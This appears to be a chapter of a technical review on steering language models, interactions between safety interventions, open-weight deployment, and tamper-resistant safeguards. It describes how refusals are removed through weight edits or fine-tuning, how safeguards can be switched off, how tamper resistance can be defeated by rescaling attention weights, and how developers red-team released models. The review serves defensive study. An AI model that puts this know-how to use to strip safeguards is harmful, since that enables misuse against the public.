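*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes that the order of fixed vectors added at one layer doesn't matter, because v₁ + v₂ equals v₂ + v₁. Conditional steering loses this advantage, because a rule that checks whether an activation is below a threshold may reach a different decision if another vector has already moved the activation.

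Steering can also interfere with safety training. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a sycophancy vector raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 percentage points. The paper's method learns which component of a vector harms safety and removes it. This brought the attack success rate below its original level. Removing an average of the harmful components found in several vectors still left an increase of 4.7 points, so a developer who wants the full benefit has to repeat the procedure for every new vector.

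### Deriving combinable vectors from weight changes

Developers can often combine fine-tuned behaviours by adding up the weight changes. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use this to make steering vectors that combine better. They train a separate LoRA addition, ΔW_k, for each behaviour and give it an adjustable strength s_k:

W(s) = W + Σ s_k ΔW_k

At zero strength, this is the original model. They then calculate how quickly the activations h in a chosen layer start to change as each strength rises from zero, and average the result over M prompts:

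v_k = (1/M) Σ_m ∂h(x_m, s)/∂s_k, at s = 0

These averages are the steering vectors. The serving software multiplies each one by its strength s_k and adds it in the usual way. For small strengths, this approximates the effect of the combined weight changes. The approximation gets worse as the strengths increase, because the effect of one weight change starts to depend on the others. The error grows roughly with the square of the strength and with the curvature of the activations' response. Kunda and colleagues therefore add a training step that limits this curvature and learns small corrections for combinations of behaviours.

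One study tested a new steering method on three small models, using three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. Across every combination of the styles, the models showed the requested style 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method. Most of the advantage came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the new method scored 64.7% and the next-best method 25.4%. The lead was only 3.3 points on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Gemma-4-E2B.

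Merging the weight changes themselves scored 79.9%. Some of the gap between merging and steering may come from the test design, since the merged changes acted in every layer and the steering vectors in only one. First-Order Steering also requires fine-tuning for each behaviour, which removes one of the main reasons to use steering. It would make most sense for a deployer who already has the LoRA additions and wants to adjust their strengths while the model runs.

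### The order of changes to the weights

With two changes to the weights, either can come first, and with four there are 24 possible orders. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, were among the first to test systematically how much the order matters. They combined three kinds of change: editing individual facts, unlearning dangerous knowledge, and compressing the model so that it runs more cheaply. For each pair they scored success from 0 to 1 in both orders, s_AB and s_BA, and computed two quantities:

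- order-free error = 1 − max(s_AB, s_BA)
- order sensitivity = |s_AB − s_BA|

The 417 combinations tested, mostly on Llama-3 8B, included some extreme cases. When fact editing with LoRA was combined with unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to make unwanted text less likely, the edits worked perfectly in one order and failed completely in the other, giving an order-free error of 0 and an order sensitivity of 1.

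The order also affected how well a safety measure worked. When one unlearning method was followed by pruning (setting some weights to zero), the model got 28% of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When pruning came first, it got about 50% right. This matters to anyone who compresses an open-weight model before adding safeguards. No order was always best, however. For edits to facts, one way of storing the weights with less precision worked better before the edits and another worked better after them.

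Little of this showed up in MMLU scores. For one editing method paired with one pruning method, the order in which they were applied made no difference to MMLU but changed the edits' success rate by 24 percentage points.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, ran a similar test on training meant to improve safety, privacy or fairness. They applied six methods in ordered pairs to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for 144 combinations. In 57 of them, the second method reduced its own risk but increased the risk that the first had reduced. They measured the share of the first method's benefit that was lost as

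(risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk at the start − risk after the first)

On Llama-3.2-1B, preference optimisation reduced the attack success rate from about 65% to 46.7%. Unlearning private facts then raised it to 51.0%, undoing 23% of the reduction. When the model had instead first undergone adversarial training, which trains it against deliberately difficult inputs, the same unlearning lowered the attack success rate further, from 29.5% to 25.9%.

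Adding adversarial safety training after a fairness method caused the most consistent conflict. It reversed 19% to 72% of the reduction in stereotyping on all six models with both fairness methods. MMLU scores again stayed close to their original level in most combinations. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller conflicts may be due to chance.

Researchers examined eleven selected cases in which a model was trained with one defence and then another. They checked whether the second round of training moved the model's activations back along the direction in which the first had moved them. It did so in all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened and in none of the other three. They then added a training penalty for this reversal. In six cases where the two methods conflicted, the penalty prevented the earlier protection from weakening while keeping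 at least 96.9% of the second method's benefit. Six hand-picked cases can't establish how often the penalty works. Using it also requires copies of the model from before and after the first defence.

Researchers may be able to predict which defences will conflict without testing every combination. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents a method that correctly predicted whether defences would work together in 86% of 30 new combinations, though the paper covers machine learning in general.

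### Steering after further training

Training can also change how a model responds to steering. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the original model's and from those the other methods produced. The two fine-tuning methods used the same prompts, but ORPO used a different selection, so the differences involving ORPO may partly reflect the data.

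Steering Llama along the refusal direction quickly destroyed its performance on 200 MMLU questions:

| Steering strength α | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma's scores hardly changed under any of the three methods. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety and knowledge share some internal directions in Llama but are separate in Gemma. But the scale of activations also differs between models, so the same α may be a much stronger intervention on Llama.

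The training method also affected how much steering improved safety. On Gemma, steering lowered the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 points after fine-tuning with reasoning, but by only 8 points after ordinary fine-tuning.

A steering vector can still work after the model is trained further. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) transferred vectors that improve mathematical performance between original and fine-tuned versions of the same models, and most still helped. Refusal vectors may be less stable, because safety training deliberately changes refusal behavior.

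Developers can also build steering into the weights, which removes the runtime cost. To suppress a direction d of length one, they replace each relevant weight matrix W with

W' = W − a d dᵀW

where a sets the strength. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used this to remove refusals from five models, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. Removing refusals is the opposite of a safety measure, but it makes the effect easy to track. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%, then rose to 61% after supervised fine-tuning, even though only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. After reinforcement learning on different data, it was still 7%.

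On average, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the change to the weights and restored refusals by another route. The effect of a steering change that makes a model more cautious could fade in the same way, and inspecting the weights would not reveal it. Glass and colleagues therefore recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. With runtime steering, the developer can at least compute a new vector from the retrained model, but the Llama results are a reason to retest the model's abilities too.

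## What a deployer of an open-weight model can switch off

A safety intervention only helps if the deployer keeps it in place. The work needed to run an open-weight model without a safeguard depends mainly on whether the safeguard came with the download.

A typical download contains the weights, a description of the model's architecture and the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens. Ordinary serving software loads these files and draws each token from the model's probabilities. It runs the developer's classifiers, mixes in a safer model or adds a steering vector only if the deployer sets that up. The effects of safety training are in the weights, so they are present from the first request.

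| Safeguard | In the download? | How a deployer loses it |
|---|---|---|
| External classifier | No, though the developer may offer one separately | By not running it |
| Probe | Usually not | By not running it, or by retraining the model so that the probe no longer fits its activations |
| Decoding rule | No | By using ordinary decoding |
| Steering vector added at run time | No | By using ordinary serving software |
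| Safety instructions in the prompt | Sometimes, as a default text | By deleting or replacing the text |
| Steering stored in the weights | Yes | By altering the weights, deliberately or through further training |
| Safety training | Yes | By altering the weights, deliberately or through further training |

By default, a deployer of an open-weight model gets the model's safety training but no classifier, and has to act to change either. How much this default matters depends on what the deployer wants.

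### Oversight, adaptation and misuse

A start-up that downloads a model for its customer-service chat may leave out a safety classifier because its engineers don't know that the developer's hosted version has one, or because of the added computation, which is proportionally greatest for small models. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a downloadable safety classifier with 3 billion parameters. It would add about 38% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model, but only about 6% to that of Mistral Large 4, which according to Mistral uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters at a time.

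Reuters reported in January 2026 (Vicens, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*) that researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys had found, over 293 days, thousands of servers running open models outside the security controls of the major AI platforms. In hundreds of cases, someone had also removed the model's own guardrails. The figures suggest that most operators had left the safety training intact and added no other safeguards, although the researchers could count only the removals they detected. The researchers also warned that criminals could take over such servers and use them for spam or phishing, so careless deployers can enable malicious use.

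Other deployers have a good reason to change a safeguard. A toxicology laboratory needs answers about poisons, and a security firm needs to attack its clients' systems to test them. If an external classifier blocks the answers the laboratory needs, the laboratory can loosen the classifier's threshold, check the results and reverse the change the next day. If the refusals come from safety training, the laboratory has to alter the weights, which may also weaken refusals it wanted to keep.

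Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's safeguards. A law firm that fine-tunes a model to draft contracts could lose some of these safeguards without noticing.

This doesn't always happen. As a control in their study of stored steering, Glass and colleagues fine-tuned five ordinary models on OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers. The average refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 90% to 94%. The few refusals in OpenOrca may have been enough to keep the models refusing. The test consisted of 100 openly harmful requests, so it could have missed a loss of resistance to jailbreaks.

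Someone who wants harmful output will not run a screen, and safety training is only a small obstacle. The proposal *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A malicious deployer may not even have to spend that because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one person can alter a model and share it with many others, who then only have to download it.

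Hardware can be a bigger obstacle than the safeguards. At four bits per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues argue that this risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models requires so much computing power and expertise. Smaller models lack this protection because they need less computing power.

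### When somebody else runs the model

A customer of a hosted model can't remove the provider's classifier or replace its decoding rule, because the provider runs the software that applies them. The provider can also relax a safeguard for one customer and restore it later, as Anthropic can for the cybersecurity organisations that use Claude Mythos 5.

Some providers give up part of their control over a hosted model by letting customers fine-tune it. *MAIAM* also cites researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through the provider's fine-tuning service. The provider can still inspect the training data, screen the altered model's replies and close the account, but it can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's machine.

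Some companies host open-weight models for other businesses. These customers can't switch off the host's safety screening, but they can move to another host or download the weights themselves. The screening therefore protects against customers who are careless or would find moving inconvenient, but does little to stop a determined one.

### Storing a runtime fix in the weights

A developer who worries about careless deployers would want the downloaded model to include a runtime fix. Some kinds of steering can be included with the method Glass and colleagues used to remove refusals.

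Take sycophancy. Suppose the developer has found a direction d, of length one, along which a model's activations move when it tells users what they want to hear. While the model runs, software could measure how far each activation h lies along d and take that part away:

h' = h − d(dᵀh)

If a layer's output is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the part along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2d leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along d.

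The developer can do this subtraction in advance. A layer's output is Wz, where W is a matrix of weights and z is the list of numbers that the matrix receives. Removing the part along d gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − d dᵀW)z

so the developer can replace W with W' = W − d dᵀW before release. The edit then costs nothing to run. The activations passing between layers are a running total of what each layer has added. If the developer edits every matrix that adds to this total, including the table of starting values for the tokens, nothing can write along d.

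Ordinary steering subtracts the same vector αv from every activation, whether or not the model is being sycophantic. No change to W can reproduce this constant offset, because Wz is zero whenever z is zero and the offset is not. It has to go into the layer's bias term b:

Wz + b becomes Wz + (b − αv)

Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset cannot go into the weights, while Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, store one in the bias. These are compatible if "weights" means only the matrices. Many open models, including the Llama family, have no bias terms in the relevant layers, so the developer has to add them and the deployer's software has to support the changed layout.

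The two edits would also affect sycophancy differently. Removing d reduces an activation's component along d to zero and no further, so activations without that component don't change. Adding a constant offset shifts every activation, and a large offset could make the model contrary. But if honest agreement with a user who is right also lies partly along d, removing d would remove that part too.

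### Edits that adapt to the activation

WAQS stores a form of steering whose push varies with the activation. Zhu and Khalili train a probe that scores each activation with a quadratic formula:

f(h) = hᵀQh + wᵀh + c

where training sets the matrix Q, the vector w and the constant c. The direction in which this score rises fastest is 2Qh + w, so steering along it gives

h' = h + α(2Qh + w) = (I + 2αQ)h + αw

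where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, and a negative α makes the model less sycophantic. The push depends on h, but only through multiplication by a fixed matrix and addition of a fixed vector. When h is the output Wz + b, both fit into the layer:

W' = (I + 2αQ)W and b' = (I + 2αQ)b + αw

Zhu and Khalili prove that steering along the slope of a smooth score reduces to a fixed matrix and a fixed vector only if the score is no more complicated than a quadratic. For more complicated scores, software has to compute the steering for every token.

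The same reasoning rules out some interventions from earlier sections. The mirror rule acts only when an activation is below a threshold, and a single matrix cannot express that condition. It also cannot express a rule that compares two models' probabilities. A developer could train the model to imitate such a rule, but that would be an ordinary training-time fix, with the approximations and side effects that training brings.

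In their sycophancy test, Zhu and Khalili gave a model two possible answers and measured how steering changed the gap between their probabilities. Steering away from sycophancy with a quadratic probe moved the gap by 0.078, about twice as much as contrastive activation addition (0.040) or a linear probe (0.036). All three effects were small. The gap can run from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.078 shifts the probability of the sycophantic answer by about four percentage points.

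A second experiment also supports adapting the push to the activation. Zhu and Khalili replaced the changing push with its average on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of Llama-2-7B's answers that a judge model rated true fell from 41.6% to 38.6%, close to the 38.1% from an ordinary linear probe.

The method can be stored exactly in the weights only if it steers at the input or output of a weight matrix. Steering usually acts on the running total between layers, part of which skips each layer without passing through any matrix, so the software would have to do the multiplication while the model runs. For activations of 4,096 numbers, multiplying by a full matrix takes about 34 million operations per token, or 0.2% of a forward pass through Llama 3.1 8B. The added computation is negligible, but the deployer again has to set up special software and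 can leave it out.

### Editing only some components

Removing a direction from every layer treats all parts of the model alike. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, change only the attention heads and individual neurons that seem to matter for the behaviour. (An attention head is one of several parallel units that decide which earlier tokens to draw on.) For a component with matrix W and a steering vector v scaled to length one, the edit is

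W' = W + λ v vᵀW / ‖Wᵀv‖

This has the same form as the sycophancy edit, except that each component has its own strength λ, which can be positive or negative. To set it, they take the cosine g between v and the component's average output. A positive g means that the component already pushes toward the behaviour and a negative one that it pushes against it. Then

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρs, 0) / (ρ(1 − s))

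where ρ limits the total amount of editing and s controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.3 and s = 0.5, a component with g = 0.10 gets no edit, while one with g = 0.45 gets λ = 2. No training is necessary.

The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused, averaged over two kinds of attack. It also shows the share it refused of about 1,000 harmless requests chosen because they look risky.

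| Version | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Runtime steering, moderate | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Runtime steering, strongest tested | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

When both models had an over-refusal rate of about 66%, the edited model refused 88.1% of jailbreaks and the steered model refused 60.5%. But the edited model's average score in mathematics, programming and common sense fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

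The loss of ability varied widely between models. Llama-2-70B-Chat's refusal rate on jailbreaks rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model that also reads images, the refusal rate rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and average ability fell by less than a point. A developer would have to measure the loss on each model before release, because the deployer receives the side effects along with the safeguard.

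Storing the edit in the weights also removes the adjustable strength that makes runtime steering convenient. A deployer who finds the edited model too cautious can't turn α down. The developer could publish several versions, or the original weights alongside the edited ones, but a careless deployer might pick the version without the safeguard.

### How long a stored edit lasts

Deployers often fine-tune open-weight models, so an edit also has to keep working after fine-tuning. The edit that Glass and colleagues used to weaken refusals lost most of its effect after supervised fine-tuning but almost none after reinforcement learning.

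An edit can also strengthen a behaviour, by adding a multiple of d dᵀW instead of subtracting it. When tested, this edit made models follow a request for brevity more closely, cutting the average reply from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 68.6, and after reinforcement learning 59.4.

Results after supervised fine-tuning varied widely around the average. Three Llama models kept the whole effect, and two of them gave even shorter replies. SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it, with replies going from 72.1 tokens back to 128.2, slightly above their original length. Qwen3-14B lost about 70%, but this was only ten tokens because its replies were already short before the effect was introduced.

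Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data. OpenOrca contains some refusals, which counteract an edit that weakens refusing, but little that specifically encourages long answers. If they are right, an edit that reduces sycophancy would probably survive fine-tuning on code but fade if the deployer trained the model on conversations in which the assistant keeps agreeing with customers. This remains a prediction because neither edit in the study added a safeguard. Their explanation also doesn't show why the same data left brevity intact in some models and erased it in others.

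Applying the edit again after fine-tuning may not repair the damage. Glass and colleagues suspect that the recovered behaviour no longer depends on the direction d, though they did not test this. If they are right, a deployer would need to find a new direction.

### What developers publish with the weights

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI wrote in their model card that some developers would need extra safeguards to replicate the system-level protections around its hosted models. It also acknowledged that it could not revoke access to the weights if somebody fine-tuned them for harm. A downloaded model can therefore be less protected than a hosted one even if both had equally good safety training.

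Developers can partly fill this gap by publishing guard models. Meta's Llama Guard and Mistral's Shieldstral are both separate downloads. Mistral reports that Shieldstral, which reads images as well as text, outperforms classifiers up to seven times its size. A deployer can keep using a guard after fine-tuning the main model. But the deployer still has to find the guard, pay to run it, choose a threshold and decide how to handle flagged requests, which careless deployers are the least likely to do.

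Recent releases give deployers the same freedom. When Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model in December, it said customers wanted open weights to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Deployers who run Ergo privately bypass any screen that Amazon operates, and customising the model can change the weights that hold its safety training. Amazon publishes Ergo under its own licence. A licence can give a company grounds to act against a deployer it knows about, but it has no effect on the software.

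Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 as a hosted preview on October 6, 2026, and published the weights later that month. During the preview, Mistral could have added a classifier or changed the decoding for everyone using the model. Since the release, each deployer makes those decisions, and Mistral presented self-hosting and customisation as benefits of the model. A hosted preview gives a developer time to find faults before the weights become public, although a few weeks of ordinary use may not reveal what people will do with their own copies.

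Because deployers may remove the safeguards, some developers test what the model could do without them. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Such a test helps estimate what a malicious deployer could do, which the released model's refusal rate does not measure. However, the result depends on how well the developer fine-tuned the model, and outsiders may later find better data or methods.

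For the same reason, Tse and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for open-weight releases, with lower thresholds for extra precautions. A company that hosts its model can tolerate more dangerous capabilities because it can contain part of the risk by restricting access and monitoring use. The Chinese company Z.AI, which wrote their framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, has a stake in the matter because it releases the open-weight GLM models.

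### The scale of removal

People openly share altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 whose labels indicated that someone had removed the safeguards.

Other counts are similar but don't form a consistent series. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 models in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) had already reported about 7,000 in November 2025. The searches probably used different labels, and the site removes some models. The tenfold rise since 2024 is more reliable because both numbers refer to the same label. None of the counts shows how many people use the models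 or what for, and one original model can account for many entries.

Most open-weight models seem to have safeguards that can be defeated. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one. Stokel-Walker also reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts.

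The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count altered models. It expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and its main concern is highly motivated users. Lack of skill matters less as more altered models become available, because downloading one takes no more expertise than downloading the original.

Hugging Face could make it harder to find models modified to refuse less. Its rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or write malicious code, and in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available, some from the same creator. Whether a model breaks the rules depends on its purpose, which is difficult to establish when the only change is that it refuses less, because a security firm and a criminal might want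 the same file.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes takedowns as a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but takedowns don't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public. It calls for tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, and for tools that can trace harmful models to their origin.

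## Training safeguards to survive modification of the weights

Developers cannot recall downloaded weights, so they have to build any protection against later changes into the model before release. Ordinary safety training offers very little protection because it mostly changes whether a model uses an ability, without removing the ability.

A model learns chemistry from a huge amount of text during pretraining. A much smaller amount of later training teaches it to begin some replies with a refusal, but barely changes what it knows about chemistry. Anyone who trains the refusals away can use that knowledge again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that calls this kind of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

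Xie and colleagues taught a model to refuse with only ten examples, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. Someone who has the weights can also try as many times as they like and keep the best result. Tamper resistance, the amount of work it takes them to undo a safeguard, therefore depends on the most effective attack rather than the average one.

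### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which trains a model so that later fine-tuning fails. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats three steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the dangerous ability the copy has recovered.
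3. Adjust the original model so that the next simulated attack recovers less, while keeping its behaviour on harmless text the same.

In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ E[L_safe(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L_harmless(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, E is the average over different attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. It would be very expensive to calculate exactly how a small change to the original weights carries through 64 updates. TAR instead works out which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original.

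The method's success depends heavily on the choice of L_safe. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible. The loss then spiked in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by training the model so that the attacked copy spreads its probabilities evenly over the possible next tokens of a dangerous text. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

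TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B with multiple-choice questions about hazardous parts of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which random guessing scores 25%. The figures after tampering are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before and after tampering | TAR, before and after tampering | General knowledge lost with TAR |
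|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 7.5 points |

Before tampering, RMU and TAR look about equally good. Afterwards, RMU has lost nearly all its effect, while TAR has kept most of its own. But TAR also causes a large drop in general knowledge, averaging 10.6 points, and it was less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those simulated during training.

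TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at preserving restrictions on knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against ordinary Llama. TAR also lowered a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. One likely reason for the weak protection is that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so the attacker only has to change its behavior.

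*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that TAR and similar defences were also among the safeguards that failed in the University of Waterloo's tests.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a developer filters dangerous material out of the pretraining text, an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains much less. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with material on biology that could be relevant to biological weapons.

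Their filter has two stages and works much like Anthropic's cascade of classifiers. The first stage checks each document against a list of keywords that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, and about 92% of the pretraining documents did. The second stage is a small text classifier meant to separate hazardous documents from ordinary biology among the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.42% of the total.

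They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did, and took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips. The classifier's share, 0.83%, is enough to train the model on about 4.6 billion tokens. By the break-even formula 3D/f, a screen with a 1% overhead would have to process about 1.4 trillion tokens to use as much computation. The share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same data, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text.

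O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subjects, and saw no loss of ability in unrelated ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times what the defences applied after pretraining could withstand. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text, but it didn't bring back any of the filtered knowledge. This durability would help a deployer who adapts a model without thinking about its safeguards.

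Ten thousand steps is still not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The hazardous-knowledge test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and their creators deliberately kept to fairly harmless material.

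Filtering doesn't help if the attacker supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences survived fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, since a person who has the paper can read it without the model. The ability to use supplied text could be useful in a hosted model, because the provider could give only approved biologists access to a restricted library.

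Filtering pretraining data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Two other groups filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that helping with a pathogen requires precise facts, while being abusive requires no rare information. A model may also need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it.

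Mistakes in a pretraining filter are expensive to correct, because a developer who finds that the filter removed too much or too little may have to pretrain the model again. By contrast, Anthropic could correct Fable 5's biology classifier without changing the main model.

### How quickly a model can relearn

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, published in October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model without some piece of knowledge doesn't necessarily need a lot of training to acquire it.

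Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, the output is ax, and the correct answer is x. When a = 0, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. The loss, ½(a − 1)², has a gradient of −1 at that point, so a single update with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1 and makes every output correct. One step is enough because the input already contains the answer. A large model with a good grasp of ordinary biology might likewise have less to learn than the filtering suggests.

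The second part of the argument concerns how the weights store what the model does. Suppose that an output is the product of two weights, q and k. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so one small update changes the output by an amount proportional to

q² + k²

With q = 10 and k = 0.1, the output qk is 1 and the sum q² + k² is 100.01. With q = 1 and k = 1, the output is still 1 but the sum is 2. The two versions behave identically until someone trains them, and then the first version's output changes about fifty times as fast.

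Attention heads allow the same kind of change. They compare tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by α and dividing all the keys by α leaves the model's outputs the same but changes how fine-tuning affects the model. This change, called a reparameterisation, requires no training data and only one pass over the relevant weights.

Rosati and colleagues applied it to the original Deep Ignorance models and then fine-tuned them on 1,172 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They ran each case three times and tested the resulting models on 100 other questions.

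| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned its training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. Its resistance was hardly real, since an attacker could simply reverse the rescaling. Slow recovery in one test is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the knowledge.

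Rosati and colleagues go further and call the original results "simply artifacts" of the way the weights were stored. Their experiment is too small to support that. It ran for 293 updates on quiz questions, whereas the original attack ran for 10,000 steps on scientific text. They did not repeat the longer attack with rescaled weights. Their proof about learning speed covers only plain gradient descent, and they note that other training methods need their own analysis.

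The results leave some of filtering's advantage intact. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, although with 100 questions that could be chance. The researchers also used a scaling that sped up the filtered model without looking for one that would speed up the unfiltered model. By their own reasoning, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. They also used the standard question set, in which always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so some of what the models learned may have been how to take the test.

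Filtering the training data produces a model with less knowledge of the filtered material at release, with modest drawbacks. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of training in the attacks O'Brien and colleagues tried, but other attacks might succeed in fewer. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attack. They argue that a guarantee would also have to limit how fast any attack it covers can make progress, and nobody has yet shown how to do that for a large model.

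### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the modified model could be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model of this quality from scratch.

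OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its scores on general benchmarks held up, which is direct evidence that safety training had left its abilities intact. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity, using practice hacking competitions.

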